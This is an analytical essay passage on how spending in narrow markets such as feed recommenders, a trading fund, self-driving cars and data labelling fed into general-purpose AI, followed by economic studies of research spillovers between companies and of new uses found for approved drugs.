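Even for Llama 3, Meta could not simply use machines designed for feeds. Meta's engineers explain that recommenders had required training a huge number of models on relatively few GPUs each, while language models required fewer but far larger jobs. The biggest clusters in the company's everyday data centres that used its preferred Ethernet-based network had only about 4,000 GPUs. The 16,000-GPU research cluster used a different network, InfiniBand, and wasn't closely integrated with the rest of Meta's systems. Unsure which network to choose, Meta built one large cluster with each and used both for Llama 3.

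The engineers also modified Meta's standard server to give each GPU more power and faster memory, but had no time to replace the air cooling. They moved supporting equipment out of the data halls to fit in more GPUs. At first the large clusters reached anywhere from 10% to 90% of the possible network speed, while small ones exceeded 90% without tuning. Meta had to change how it assigned jobs to machines and routed traffic between them before the large clusters could match the small ones. Experience with recommenders helped in places. For example, their training jobs had also produced heavy streams of data that were hard to spread evenly over a network.

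No public record shows that the extra chips Zuckerberg ordered went into the two clusters. If Meta had bought only what its feeds needed, it could have taken GPUs from Reels or waited for new ones, which in 2023 often took most of a year. Llama 3 might then have come a few months later, or at worst about a year. The delay would hardly have affected the most advanced models, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 more than a year before Llama 3. But it would have mattered to the many researchers and companies that built on Llama, which Meta let anyone download.

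Meta's advertising business had already helped general-purpose AI in another way, by paying for a research laboratory. Zuckerberg recalled that the company set it up about ten years earlier as a research group rather than a product, hoping its discoveries would improve everything Meta made. Its researchers developed PyTorch, free software that many AI developers now use to build and train models. PyTorch grew out of an older academic program, Torch, and Google offered a rival, TensorFlow, so without Meta, researchers would still have had tools, though clumsier ones for a while.

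### A trading fund with 10,000 GPUs

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, whose investments are chosen by computer programs. It began in 2015 and managed over 100 billion yuan by 2021, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Quantitative funds compete to predict prices slightly better than one another, and High-Flyer used machine learning to make its predictions.

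Liang said the fund's computing power grew gradually, from one GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Its first large machine, Fire-Flyer 1, had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. Fire-Flyer 2 followed in 2021. It had about 10,000 A100s and cost 1 billion yuan (around $155 million). Yu reports that in 2023 no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs.

The trading business didn't need nearly that many. Liang told Yu that for purely quantitative investing, "just a few cards would be enough". He attributed the rest to curiosity about what AI could do, including whether a simple theory could describe a whole financial market. He also said that GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that AI would need a lot of computing power. One of his business partners told the Financial Times that Liang had talked early on about building a 10,000-chip cluster to train his own models, and that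 nobody took him seriously (cited in Fortune, 2025).

The cluster's design suggests that High-Flyer saw language models as a possibility rather than the main plan. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek's own description of the cluster, explains that most popular models at the time had fewer than a billion weights and fitted easily on one GPU. High-Flyer therefore bought A100s that plug into ordinary server slots, instead of NVIDIA's more expensive DGX servers, in which fast links join all eight GPUs. It left room for links between pairs of GPUs and added them once large language models took off. A company that mainly wanted to train a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would probably have paid for the faster links from the start.

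In matrix multiplication tests, each GPU in High-Flyer's cheaper design was 83% as fast as one in a DGX server. High-Flyer's servers cost 60% as much as DGX servers and used about 40% less power. The company also arranged the network so that it needed 122 switches instead of 1,320. An and colleagues estimate the total cost at about half that of an equivalent DGX cluster.

High-Flyer's engineers made up for the slower connections with software. Like Baidu's ring all-reduce, NVIDIA's standard library combines the GPUs' corrections to the weights. It passes the numbers from GPU to GPU, which clogged the server slots. High-Flyer's version, HFReduce, copies the corrections into the server's main memory, where the ordinary processor adds up those from all eight GPUs. The servers then exchange only the totals. On this cluster, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes a second between servers, compared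 with 1.6 to 4.8 for NVIDIA's library. It also left the GPUs free to keep calculating.

They also wrote tools to share the cluster among many researchers. A scheduler could pause one person's job, save its state and resume it later, which kept the GPUs busy 99% of the time. During long training runs, a storage system called 3FS saved the model about every five minutes, so a broken chip lost them only a few minutes' work. With fairly modest changes, these tools were useful for language models. Training a 16-billion-weight language model was 7.4 times as fast on 320 GPUs as on 40, close to the ideal eightfold speedup. On 640 GPUs it was about 12 times as fast, further short of the ideal 16.

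High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would expand beyond investing, and a month later it set up DeepSeek as a separate research group. Fortune (2025) reports that the fund was under pressure from Chinese regulators at the time, so a lack of trading opportunities may have encouraged the move as much as trading profits did.

Liang said High-Flyer gave DeepSeek a research budget, computing power and engineers, and lent it staff until it could hire its own. Venture capitalists had been reluctant to invest because they wanted products and quick returns. In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that bans on shipping advanced chips to China were the problem and that money never had been. High-Flyer had bought its A100s before the United States restricted their export in October 2022, so a fund that waited for ChatGPT's release would have been too late to buy the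 same chips legally.

Trading methods contributed much less. Liang told Yu that the language models were not directly related to finance. DeepSeek's best-known early invention, multi-head latent attention, cut the memory a model needs for attention to 5% to 13% of the usual amount. It began as a young researcher's personal interest, and a team took months to make it work. Most of the people behind the model that introduced it were recent graduates or still finishing their doctorates. DeepSeek also moved beyond its original machine, using 2,048 newer H800 chips to train V3, the model underlying the R1 reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025.

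Without the trading fund, Liang would have had to find patient investors and scarce chips at the same time, which could easily have delayed DeepSeek by a year or more. General-purpose AI as a whole would have been delayed less, because OpenAI had demonstrated a reasoning model, o1, four months before DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek mainly contributed by publishing cheaper methods and downloadable models that other developers quickly used. Without DeepSeek, some of these would probably have arrived several months later.

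It's hard to call DeepSeek a result of competition between trading funds. Many funds employ excellent programmers and own large clusters, but few have released an important general-purpose model. High-Flyer's profits made DeepSeek possible, and Liang's unusual interest in AI explains why he spent them on it.

### ByteDance, Meituan and Xiaomi

ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes most of its money from ads shown alongside recommended content. It released its chatbot, Doubao, in 2023 and became one of China's leading developers of general-purpose models. Like Meta, it had to rebuild its hardware first. An and colleagues write that ByteDance's earlier training cluster mixed ordinary processors with GPUs in standard server slots. For language models, it switched to a design similar to NVIDIA's DGX, with more than 10,000 GPUs.

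Income from its other products also let ByteDance sell its models cheaply. In May 2024 DeepSeek cut the price of its V2 model to 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance was the first large company to match that price with a flagship model. Liang told ChinaTalk's interviewer that he hadn't expected this, because big companies' costs were much higher than DeepSeek's, and he compared it to the subsidised price wars of the internet era. He was a competitor and couldn't see ByteDance's accounts, but if he was right, revenue from video advertising was subsidising other companies' use of ByteDance's language model.

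Firms with even less obvious connections to AI research have since released large models too. Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-Flash in 2025. The model has 560 billion weights and uses about 27 billion of them for a typical token. Xiaomi, which makes phones, household appliances and cars, released MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion weights, in December 2025.

Meituan and Xiaomi took the essential methods and some of the expertise for their AI models from general-purpose AI developers. Meituan delivers millions of meals a day, and its routing software predicts traffic, cooking times and demand very well. But its LongCat-Flash model is a mixture of experts that uses multi-head latent attention, a method DeepSeek had published the year before, and it learned mainly from text and code. Xiaomi hired Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, to lead its own effort.

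Liang had predicted something like this in 2023, when he told Yu that both big companies and start-ups would have their own language models within about a year because the models were based on published papers and code. Once the methods are public, any company with enough money, chips and competent engineers can produce a decent model, whatever its main business is.

The narrow markets therefore gave these firms mainly cash. The firms also had data centres and staff who knew how to keep thousands of machines running, which take years to build up and probably saved each company months when it entered the field. There is much less evidence that their product data or recommendation methods made the resulting models more capable. A company also has to decide to build general-purpose models. Netflix has plenty of money and one of the world's most admired recommenders, but it has not become a major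 developer of such models.

### Feeds rebuilt like language models

Ideas from language models have since begun to change recommenders. In 2024 Meta researchers described a system that treats a person's views and likes as a sequence, like the words in a sentence, and predicts the next action using a modified form of attention. The largest version had 1.5 trillion weights and improved results by 12.4% in live tests. Its accuracy also rose steadily with training compute, as Baidu and OpenAI had found for other tasks. In 2025 Kuaishou, a Chinese rival of TikTok, introduced OneRec, which generates a list of recommended videos directly instead of using separate retrieval and ranking stages.

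Some of these systems also shrink the embedding tables by giving each video a short series of codes based on its content. Two cooking videos might share the first code and differ in the second. A few thousand codes can then describe hundreds of millions of videos, just as a limited set of syllables can form a very large number of words.

This reverse flow could make future spillovers easier. A recommender built like a language model spends more time multiplying large matrices and less time looking up rows, so it needs similar chips, networks and training software. Meta had to redesign much of its hardware before it could train Llama 3 at full scale. A company that builds its next cluster for this newer kind of recommender would have less to change before training a large language model.

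## Self-driving cars: large spending with less carried over

Self-driving cars have contributed surprisingly little to general-purpose AI, which suggests that heavy spending and fierce competition are not enough to advance it. Dozens of companies have competed to build these cars since the early 2010s, and the work requires machines to see, predict and act among people. The clearest contribution came from a supplier that hired people to label pictures of streets.

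### From desert races to robotaxis

The field began with government contests. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entry drove just over seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford won. Carnegie Mellon University won a 2007 race through mock city streets. Google put Thrun in charge of the self-driving project it started in 2009, which became the company Waymo, and hired engineers from several of the teams. DARPA's contests thus brought together many of the field's first engineers, and private companies paid for most of the later development.

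Nobody knows exactly how much companies spent on self-driving cars. Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* estimated about $80 billion for 2014 to 2017. But Ausick (2017), in *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years*, noted that more than half of this was one deal, Qualcomm's $47 billion purchase of the chipmaker NXP. Qualcomm abandoned that purchase in 2018, which leaves about $33 billion.

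McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* gives the largest total, $231 billion of disclosed investment in autonomous technology since 2010. According to a companion article, *Looking under the hood*, this includes deals with chip companies, many of which also sell to other industries. The total probably also misses much of what carmakers spend on their own research. At the other extreme, *Apple and Its Rivals Have Spent $16 Billion on Self-Driving Cars* cites a total compiled by The Information, a technology news site, for research spending by 30 companies up to about 2020. General Motors alone had put about $4.9 billion into its Cruise division by 2021, according to The Next Web (2021), and it gave up on Cruise's robotaxis three years later.

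Tens of billions of dollars is a safe estimate of spending on self-driving cars, and more than $100 billion by 2026 is plausible. Even the lower figure is in the same range as Amazon's reported losses on Alexa devices.

### How a car drives itself

Engineers traditionally divide self-driving software, called the stack, into four parts. Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control operates the steering, brakes and motor.

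Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van. Perception detects a bicycle 30 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres a second. Prediction gives it an 80% chance of swinging out around the van, so planning sets a lower speed and leaves more room, and control applies the brakes. The car repeats these steps many times a second.

Separate parts are easier to test, but each passes on only a summary. If perception sends the planner only a cyclist's position and speed, the planner can't take into account that she has just glanced over her shoulder. Engineers can add a category for glances and another for a police officer's hand signals, much as Siri's developers had to add an intent for each kind of request.

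An end-to-end system replaces most of this with one network that goes from camera images to a path. Developers train the whole network to reduce the difference between its path and the one a human driver took, so it learns to keep whatever visual details help it drive. Tesla switched city driving to such a network in early 2024, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the network replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code. But engineers find it harder to work out why a car using this kind of system made a mistake.

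The older stacks were tailored to driving, so little in them was useful for building general-purpose models. End-to-end driving networks have more in common with general-purpose models, but Tesla's came out a year after GPT-4.

### Scale AI moves from street scenes to chatbots

In the 2010s, neural networks learned to recognise pedestrians from thousands of images in which people had drawn a box around each pedestrian. Scale AI, founded in 2016, recruited people to draw the boxes. According to *Scale AI*, a profile by Index Ventures, one of the company's investors, the founders wanted to supply data for all kinds of AI but focused on self-driving cars because the cars had caught the world's attention. They found customers by carrying a laptop from booth to booth at a computer-vision conference. Waymo was an early customer, according to the company's own account, *Ten Years of Scale* (Droege,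 2026).

Scale was working on language by 2019. OpenAI had Scale's workers read four passages from a language model and pick the best. OpenAI used up to 60,000 of these choices to train a second network to predict which text people would prefer, then trained the language model to score well with that network. Scale's quality checks first needed significant work, because OpenAI wanted judgements on the model's latest output almost immediately. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, some of their answers might already have gone into training. The workers also favoured summaries that copied whole sentences, possibly because copied sentences are quick to check.

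The method worked much better a few years later. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale and the freelance site Upwork to write example answers and rank the language model's answers. OpenAI used their work to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

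Scale's driving business began to shrink at about the same time. Asplund, in *Scale at $760M ARR*, dates the decline to mid-2022, a period when companies such as Argo AI were closing or cutting their self-driving programmes. He estimates that Scale's annualised revenue nevertheless rose 158% in 2023, to $760 million, because AI developers wanted data for language models. The investment firm BOND gives revenue of $870 million for 2024, up about 160%. (The first figure extrapolates from revenue at one point in the year and the second covers a full year, so they don't show how fast Scale grew between them.)

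In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. A month later Scale cut about 200 employees and 500 contractors. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the company had been losing customers since the deal. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) describes how Scale turned towards ordinary business customers. In December 2026 Scale cut dozens more jobs in the team that serves AI developers, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026).

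Vijay Karunamurthy, a technology chief at Scale, told Fast Company Middle East that data pipelines from the self-driving years "ended up actually powering" much of generative AI. The claim is partly right, though he had an obvious interest in making it. Car companies had paid Scale to learn how to recruit, pay and check a large remote workforce, but that work taught it little about judging text. A box around a pedestrian is usually either right or wrong, whereas InstructGPT's trained labellers, who judged text, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

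OpenAI also had other suppliers. For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answered questions by browsing the web, it got about a quarter of its data from 10 Upwork freelancers and the rest from 46 contractors at Surge AI, a labelling company specialising in language. Appen, another rival of Scale, had been supplying speech data since the 1990s. OpenAI could have hired InstructGPT's 40 contractors directly, so without Scale the model would probably have come out only a few weeks or months later. Scale may have saved developers more time after 2022, when several wanted thousands of labellers at once.

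### Rare events and the people who looked for them

Nearly all driving is uneventful, so carmakers built tools to find the rare events. Suppose a car encounters a ladder falling off a truck once every 10 million miles. A million cars that each drive 30 miles a day would encounter about three a day. The company can't store video of all 30 million miles, so each car saves a clip only when an event triggers it, such as hard braking or a mismatch between camera and radar readings. Staff label the clips and retrain the network. Tesla also ran new versions of the network in customers' cars, without letting them control the car, to see where they would have acted differently from the driver.

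Chatbot developers do something similar when they search conversations for failures and have people write better answers. But researchers had studied how to choose the most useful examples to label, called active learning, since at least the 1990s, and search companies had long mined their logs for mistakes. There is no public evidence that a developer of general-purpose models adopted a carmaker's tools, so the work on self-driving cars probably saved these developers almost no time.

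Staff could have carried the practice with them. Andrej Karpathy, who led AI at Tesla, left in 2022 and then joined OpenAI (Fortune, *Tesla Dojo supercomputer project head departs*, 2023). He is an imperfect example of a spillover because he had helped found OpenAI before Tesla hired him in 2017. He returned in February 2023, after OpenAI had trained GPT-4, and stayed for about a year. Wang's move to Meta is a clearer example, since his career started with self-driving customers. People have also moved into self-driving. Vincent Vanhoucke, who helped bring neural networks to Google's speech recognition, now works at Waymo. A few famous names can't show which flow is larger, and a count of job moves in both directions would be much better evidence.

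### Tesla's chips and the Dojo computer

Tesla began putting its own chip in its cars in 2019. Like Google's first TPU, the chip runs already-trained networks. In 2021, Tesla announced Dojo, a supercomputer for training networks, which used Tesla's own D1 chip. The Decoder's *Tesla has shut down its Dojo supercomputer project* reports that Dojo was meant to process video from Tesla's cars and train both their driving software and Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. Dojo went into production in July 2023.

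Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, after about twenty engineers had left. Musk wrote that "all paths converged to AI6", a future Tesla chip, and that the second Dojo was "an evolutionary dead end", according to BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end*. Five months later Tesla revived the project, this time for computing in space, according to Jacobs's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown*.

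The design has changed as well. Dojo relied on fast memory built into the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap*, from November 2026, reports that the third version will use high-bandwidth memory, as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs do. Tesla is therefore adopting the industry's usual arrangement after five years.

Dojo and the TPU both started with a narrow product, but Google had many other uses for its chip, while Tesla had only its cars and a robot still in development. Tesla also kept buying NVIDIA's GPUs throughout. No developer is known to have trained a leading general-purpose model on Dojo, so general-purpose AI would have arrived at the same time without it.

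There is a stronger case that Tesla's in-car chips have a second use. In November 2026 Musk said that the next one, AI5, would go into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, while the cars stayed on the older AI4 (Faisal (2026), *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*). Tesla's training clusters will get it too, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw Computing Power* (2026). Car buyers paid for the earlier chips and for the team that learned to design them. But Tesla has planned the robot since 2021, so it surely designed AI5 partly for Optimus, and the car business only partly explains the chip.

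### General models learn to drive

Transfer from general-purpose AI to self-driving cars is much easier to document than transfer in the other direction. In October 2024 Waymo published *EMMA*, a research model adapted from Google's Gemini. EMMA treats driving as a series of questions about pictures. Given camera images and an instruction such as "turn left", it writes out the car's next positions as plain text. It can also list the objects around the car or describe the layout of the road. One EMMA model trained on several of these tasks matched or beat versions trained on one task each. It needed a lot of computing power to run and could not use lidar, so it was still some way from being ready for use in taxis.

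Other companies have built vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce movements. In late 2025, NVIDIA released Alpamayo-R1, a 10-billion-parameter model for driving. It outputs the car's path and a short explanation of each manoeuvre. The Chinese carmakers Li Auto and Xpeng have developed similar models for the cars they sell.

Waymo also uses a general model for its simulations. Its World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, adapts Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a successor to Genie. Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can ask for snow, a different time of day or an elephant in the road, whereas a simulator built on a game engine would need someone to model the elephant first.

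Waymo says most of the industry's simulation models learn only from the road data that each company collects. Waymo is the most experienced company in the field, and its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but it still needed a model trained on general video to simulate road conditions its fleet had never recorded, such as a tornado.

### Driving and seeing in late 2026

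Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week. The company's own analysis found that, over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT, who cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so past miles may be weak evidence about the current cars.

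Self-driving cars still have trouble with unusual road layouts. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. It also issued two recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. At the end of November one recall still had no fix.

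Companies have built machines that see well enough to drive through cities more safely than people do, but general-purpose models are much weaker at seeing than at reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden objects were a recurring problem. A car's perception system constantly has to judge positions, directions and paths, count objects, and recognize partly hidden ones.

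The ranking of the models is also some evidence of limited carryover from self-driving cars. Google should find it easiest to reuse driving technology because it and Waymo share a parent company, Alphabet. But the best score on the vision questions went to GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI, which has no driving business. The questions came in groups of four, and Astra answered all four correctly on all four tries in 90% of the groups, compared with 77% for Google's best model.

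These results hint that driving perception has not spread to general models, but they are far from proof. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions to make models fail, and 58% of the final set include an image, so a large share of visual errors was likely from the start. The best models also got 96% to 98% of all the questions right on a single try. The results also don't show how the models would have done if nobody had ever worked on driving. Still, the weakness also appears in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, where visual perception accounted for 53% of 8,573 failures.

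### Why so little carried over

Self-driving car companies keep most of their data to themselves. Waymo has published some for researchers since 2019, but the first release contained 1,000 clips of 20 seconds each, or less than six hours of driving. Traffic video may also be of limited use to a general model, which can learn what streets look like from the internet.

Safety rules direct much of the spending towards one vehicle on particular roads. California will lift its freeway restrictions only when Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo's engineers will have to put a lot of time into this, and they should, but a record of how one model of taxi behaves around these hazards won't help anyone build a better chatbot.

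A car's computer also limits the size of its networks. At 65 miles an hour a car covers about 29 metres a second, so it can't wait half a second for a distant data centre to answer. Reports put the memory of Tesla's AI5 chip at between 72 gigabytes (HardverFokusz.hu's report on the AI5 and AI6 chips, 2026) and about 96. Even at one byte per weight, that is room for fewer than 100 billion weights, while Meituan's LongCat-Flash has 560 billion. Tesla's cars will have to use AI4, which has about a tenth of AI5's computing power. Driving engineers were working hard to keep their networks small while developers of general models were learning what happens when networks get bigger.

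Finally, driving skill is specific to controlling a car. A driver mainly controls direction and speed, but a humanoid robot must control dozens of joints and pick things up. *Tesla Reveals Optimus Timetable* (Hu, 2026) reports that Musk acknowledged this difference on Tesla's October 2026 earnings call. He said Optimus has no fleet of cars to collect its training data, so Tesla must build many robots and let them practise. This suggests that years of video from Tesla's cars are not enough to teach a robot tasks such as folding laundry.

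It may be too early to judge. Eight years passed between Oh and Jung's experiment on a gaming card and AlexNet, and Tesla's end-to-end network for city driving is less than three years old. A self-driving car is a robot that judges distances, anticipates what people will do and acts in time, and a general-purpose robot will need the same abilities. On this view, the benefits will appear once humanoid robots are used outside the laboratory. Musk expects to deliver Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027, though he often misses his own deadlines.

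Tesla's chips and its experience of mass-producing them could well give it a head start in robotics. The case that driving data and methods will help is weaker, because robot developers and Waymo alike can now start from general models that already recognise most objects and understand instructions. A fair test would be to train two copies of a robot's network, one with driving video and one without, and see which learns new household tasks faster.

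## Statistical studies of research spillovers

Case histories of four famous or expensive markets can't give the base rate at which research for one purpose turns out to be useful for another. Statistical studies come closer. They also guard against picking only successes, because a study of every new drug from a given period includes the ones that led nowhere.

### Neighbours and rivals

One company's research can help or hurt another company. If a chipmaker develops a better memory circuit, a company that uses similar circuits in medical scanners can learn from it. A rival chipmaker can learn from it too, but may also lose customers. A study that measured only whether companies do well when others spend on research would not separate these two effects.

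In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2007; final version 2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated these two effects using data on US companies from 1980 to 2001. They compared companies by the technology classes of their patents and, separately, by the industries they sold in, so two companies could be close in technology but far apart in their markets.

Closeness is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a games-chip company has 80% of its patents in graphics and 20% in memory, while a scanner company has 60% in graphics and 40% in sensors. They overlap only in graphics, and multiplying their graphics shares gives 0.48. Dividing by the length of each list of shares (the square root of the sum of their squares, here 0.82 and 0.72) gives a closeness of 0.81. The same calculation for their sales gives 0, because they sell in different industries. If the chip company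 has built up $1 billion of research, it adds about $810 million to the pool that the scanner company can learn from and nothing to the pool of research by the scanner company's rivals.

*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and nearly three times as many companies. The table shows the percentage change in a company's results associated with a 1% increase in each pool.

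| | Original study | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, more research by technological neighbours | +0.38 | +0.32 |
| Market value, more research by rivals | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Patents, more research by technological neighbours | +0.42 | +0.28 |
| Patents, more research by rivals | no clear effect | −0.08 |
| Productivity, more research by technological neighbours | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Productivity, more research by rivals | no clear effect | no clear effect |

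These correlations could be misleading. When a field becomes promising, every company in it may spend more on research and do well, even if none learns from the others. The economists therefore used changes in US tax credits for research, which make research cheaper for some companies than for others. If a tax change leads a company's technological neighbours to spend more on research and the company then does better, a promising field is a less likely explanation.

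In the update, this method reduced the estimated effect of neighbours' research on market value from 0.32 to 0.10. Investors' enthusiasm for whole fields may explain much of the higher figure. The estimated effects on patents and productivity persisted.

### Why the ratio rose from three to four

The private return to research is what the company that pays for it gains, and the social return is what the whole economy gains. Lucking and colleagues calculate them as follows:

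social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + ½ × 0.086) = 13.6%

The typical company in the sample had annual sales of 2.345 times its accumulated research. A 1% increase in a company's research raised its own output by 0.015%, and a 1% increase in its neighbours' research raised its output by 0.231%. A 1% increase in rivals' research lowered its market value by 0.086%, and the calculation treats half of that loss as sales that move to the company doing the research. An extra dollar of research therefore adds about 58 cents a year to economic output, but the company that spent it gains less than 14 cents.

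About 10 of the 13.6 percentage points in the private return come from taking business from rivals. On these figures, companies do research largely to win customers from one another, and most of the benefit to the economy comes from what other companies learn. Narrow competition would have to work in roughly this way to fund general-purpose AI.

Companies also seem to respond to their rivals' research by doing more of their own. Lucking and colleagues found that a 10% increase in rivals' research was associated with a 5.4% increase in research relative to sales, but only from 1995. More research by rivals was also associated with fewer patents, so it is unclear whether the extra spending produced more inventions.

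The 2013 version of the original study concluded that social returns were at least twice private returns. Its main estimates were a social return of 55.0% and a private return of 20.7%, a ratio of 2.7, which Lucking and colleagues round to 3. In the update the ratio is 4.2, which they round to 4. The ratio rose mainly because companies' private return on their research fell, while the social return barely changed.

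Part of the difference may come from the new sample, which includes many more small and medium-sized companies. But within that sample, the link between a company's own research and its market value was 37% weaker in 2010–2015 than in the late 1980s, so some of the fall in private returns is probably real.

These results make the history of gaming cards look less like a fluke. Technology regularly spreads between companies that work on similar problems but do not compete for customers. Bloom and colleagues also found spillovers when they studied three high-tech sectors separately.

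Neither study measures AI capability. A company that uses a neighbour's idea to make a cheaper printer counts as much as one that uses it to train a better model. Both studies cover publicly listed companies, so they leave out university laboratories such as the one that built AlexNet. They also treat a company's reuse of its own research as part of its private return rather than a spillover. If Google builds a chip for voice search and later trains language models on its successors, the benefit counts as Google's return on its own research.

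The standard measure of closeness also leaves out learning between companies whose patents fall in entirely different classes. When Lucking and colleagues used a second measure that includes learning between related classes, the estimated effects on market value rose by about 60%. Even that measure would probably miss a technology that is put to a completely unrelated use.

### Second uses for drugs

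Economists call such jumps exaptations. In *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017) counted them in the drug industry. They believe this was the first such count in any industry. They studied 83 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1998 and 2000. By 2013, a standard reference database listed 430 further uses for these drugs, of which 179 (42%) were exaptations.

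They decided which uses qualified by looking up the original disease and the new one in an international classification of diseases, which is arranged like a tree with 17 main branches. The farther apart the two diseases were, the more likely the drug had acquired a new function. They excluded 26 uses that were not really discoveries, because scientific papers had mentioned them before the drug went on sale.

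A drug's place on the tree can be misleading, since a painkiller for cancer patients may end up on the cancer branch. Two of the researchers therefore also checked how each drug worked in the body. Based on the tree alone, about half of the new uses would have counted as exaptations, so 42% is the more cautious figure.

Exaptations were unevenly distributed. Of the 83 drugs, 46 had none, while thalidomide had 45, a quarter of all exaptations. Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and caused severe birth defects. In 1964 a doctor gave it to a leprosy patient who was in too much pain to rest, and a serious complication of the disease cleared up. Andriani and colleagues classed about 20 of the 430 new uses as radical, meaning they gave doctors a new or vastly better treatment for a disease they had treated badly or not at all. Nearly all of these were exaptations, and seven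 were uses of thalidomide.

If computing is similar, most narrow products will contribute nothing to general-purpose AI, but a few, such as the graphics chip, will contribute a great deal. The average contribution would then be a poor predictor of what any particular product contributes.

But drugs may not resemble computing. Millions of people with different bodies and illnesses take the same pill, so doctors can discover a new use without anyone redesigning the drug. American doctors may also prescribe drugs for uses the regulator has not approved, and about 21% of prescriptions are of this kind. Graphics chips needed much more work before they were convenient for training neural networks. But programmers can rewrite software, which nobody can do with a molecule already on sale, so exaptation could instead be more common in computing.

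Andriani and colleagues chose drugs partly because they are easy to study. Regulators record what a drug is for when it first goes on sale, and databases list its later uses. The researchers know of no other industry with such records.

The 42% is the share of new uses that were exaptations, not the chance that a given product will help a particular field such as AI. That chance must be far lower, because a product can have many new uses without any of them involving AI.

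### Borrowing between patent fields

Patents cover many more industries than the drug study. In *Innovation beyond intention*, He, Lee and Lee (2024) analysed 3.4 million US patents from 1980 to 2010, looking for patents that closely resembled the earlier patents they cited but belonged to different fields. They used a language model to compare the patents' summaries, and used official classification codes to measure how far apart the fields were.

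The exaptation score for a patent and an earlier patent it cites is their text similarity multiplied by the distance between their fields. For example, a 1983 patent on inserting foreign genes into cells has a text similarity of 0.37 to a patent it cites and a field distance of 0.88, so the pair scores 0.33. Patents whose lowest score was high tended to be more disruptive, meaning that later inventors cited them without also citing their predecessors.

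This method can't show how common exaptation is, because He and colleagues chose the rate themselves. They labeled patents as driven by exaptation if their scores were in the top 10%, 20% or 30%.

The trends are also ambiguous. The average patent's maximum score rose by between 28% and 39% over the period, depending on the field, which suggests more borrowing from distant fields. But the share of patents that drew mainly on such borrowing fell. Longer citation lists could explain both trends, since a patent that cites more predecessors is likely to have a higher maximum score and a lower minimum score.

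Counts of patent citations also leave out much of the history of AI. For example, they would largely omit the neural network that Oh and Jung ran on a gaming card and described in a research paper, and AlexNet, whose code Krizhevsky and colleagues released for anyone to download.

### What changed after 2012

Research papers are a better record of AI. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) used software to find deep-learning papers among roughly 131,000 computer science papers on a preprint server. Their share rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards, and increased in nearly every branch of computer science. Deep-learning papers were also over-represented among the most cited papers in most branches.

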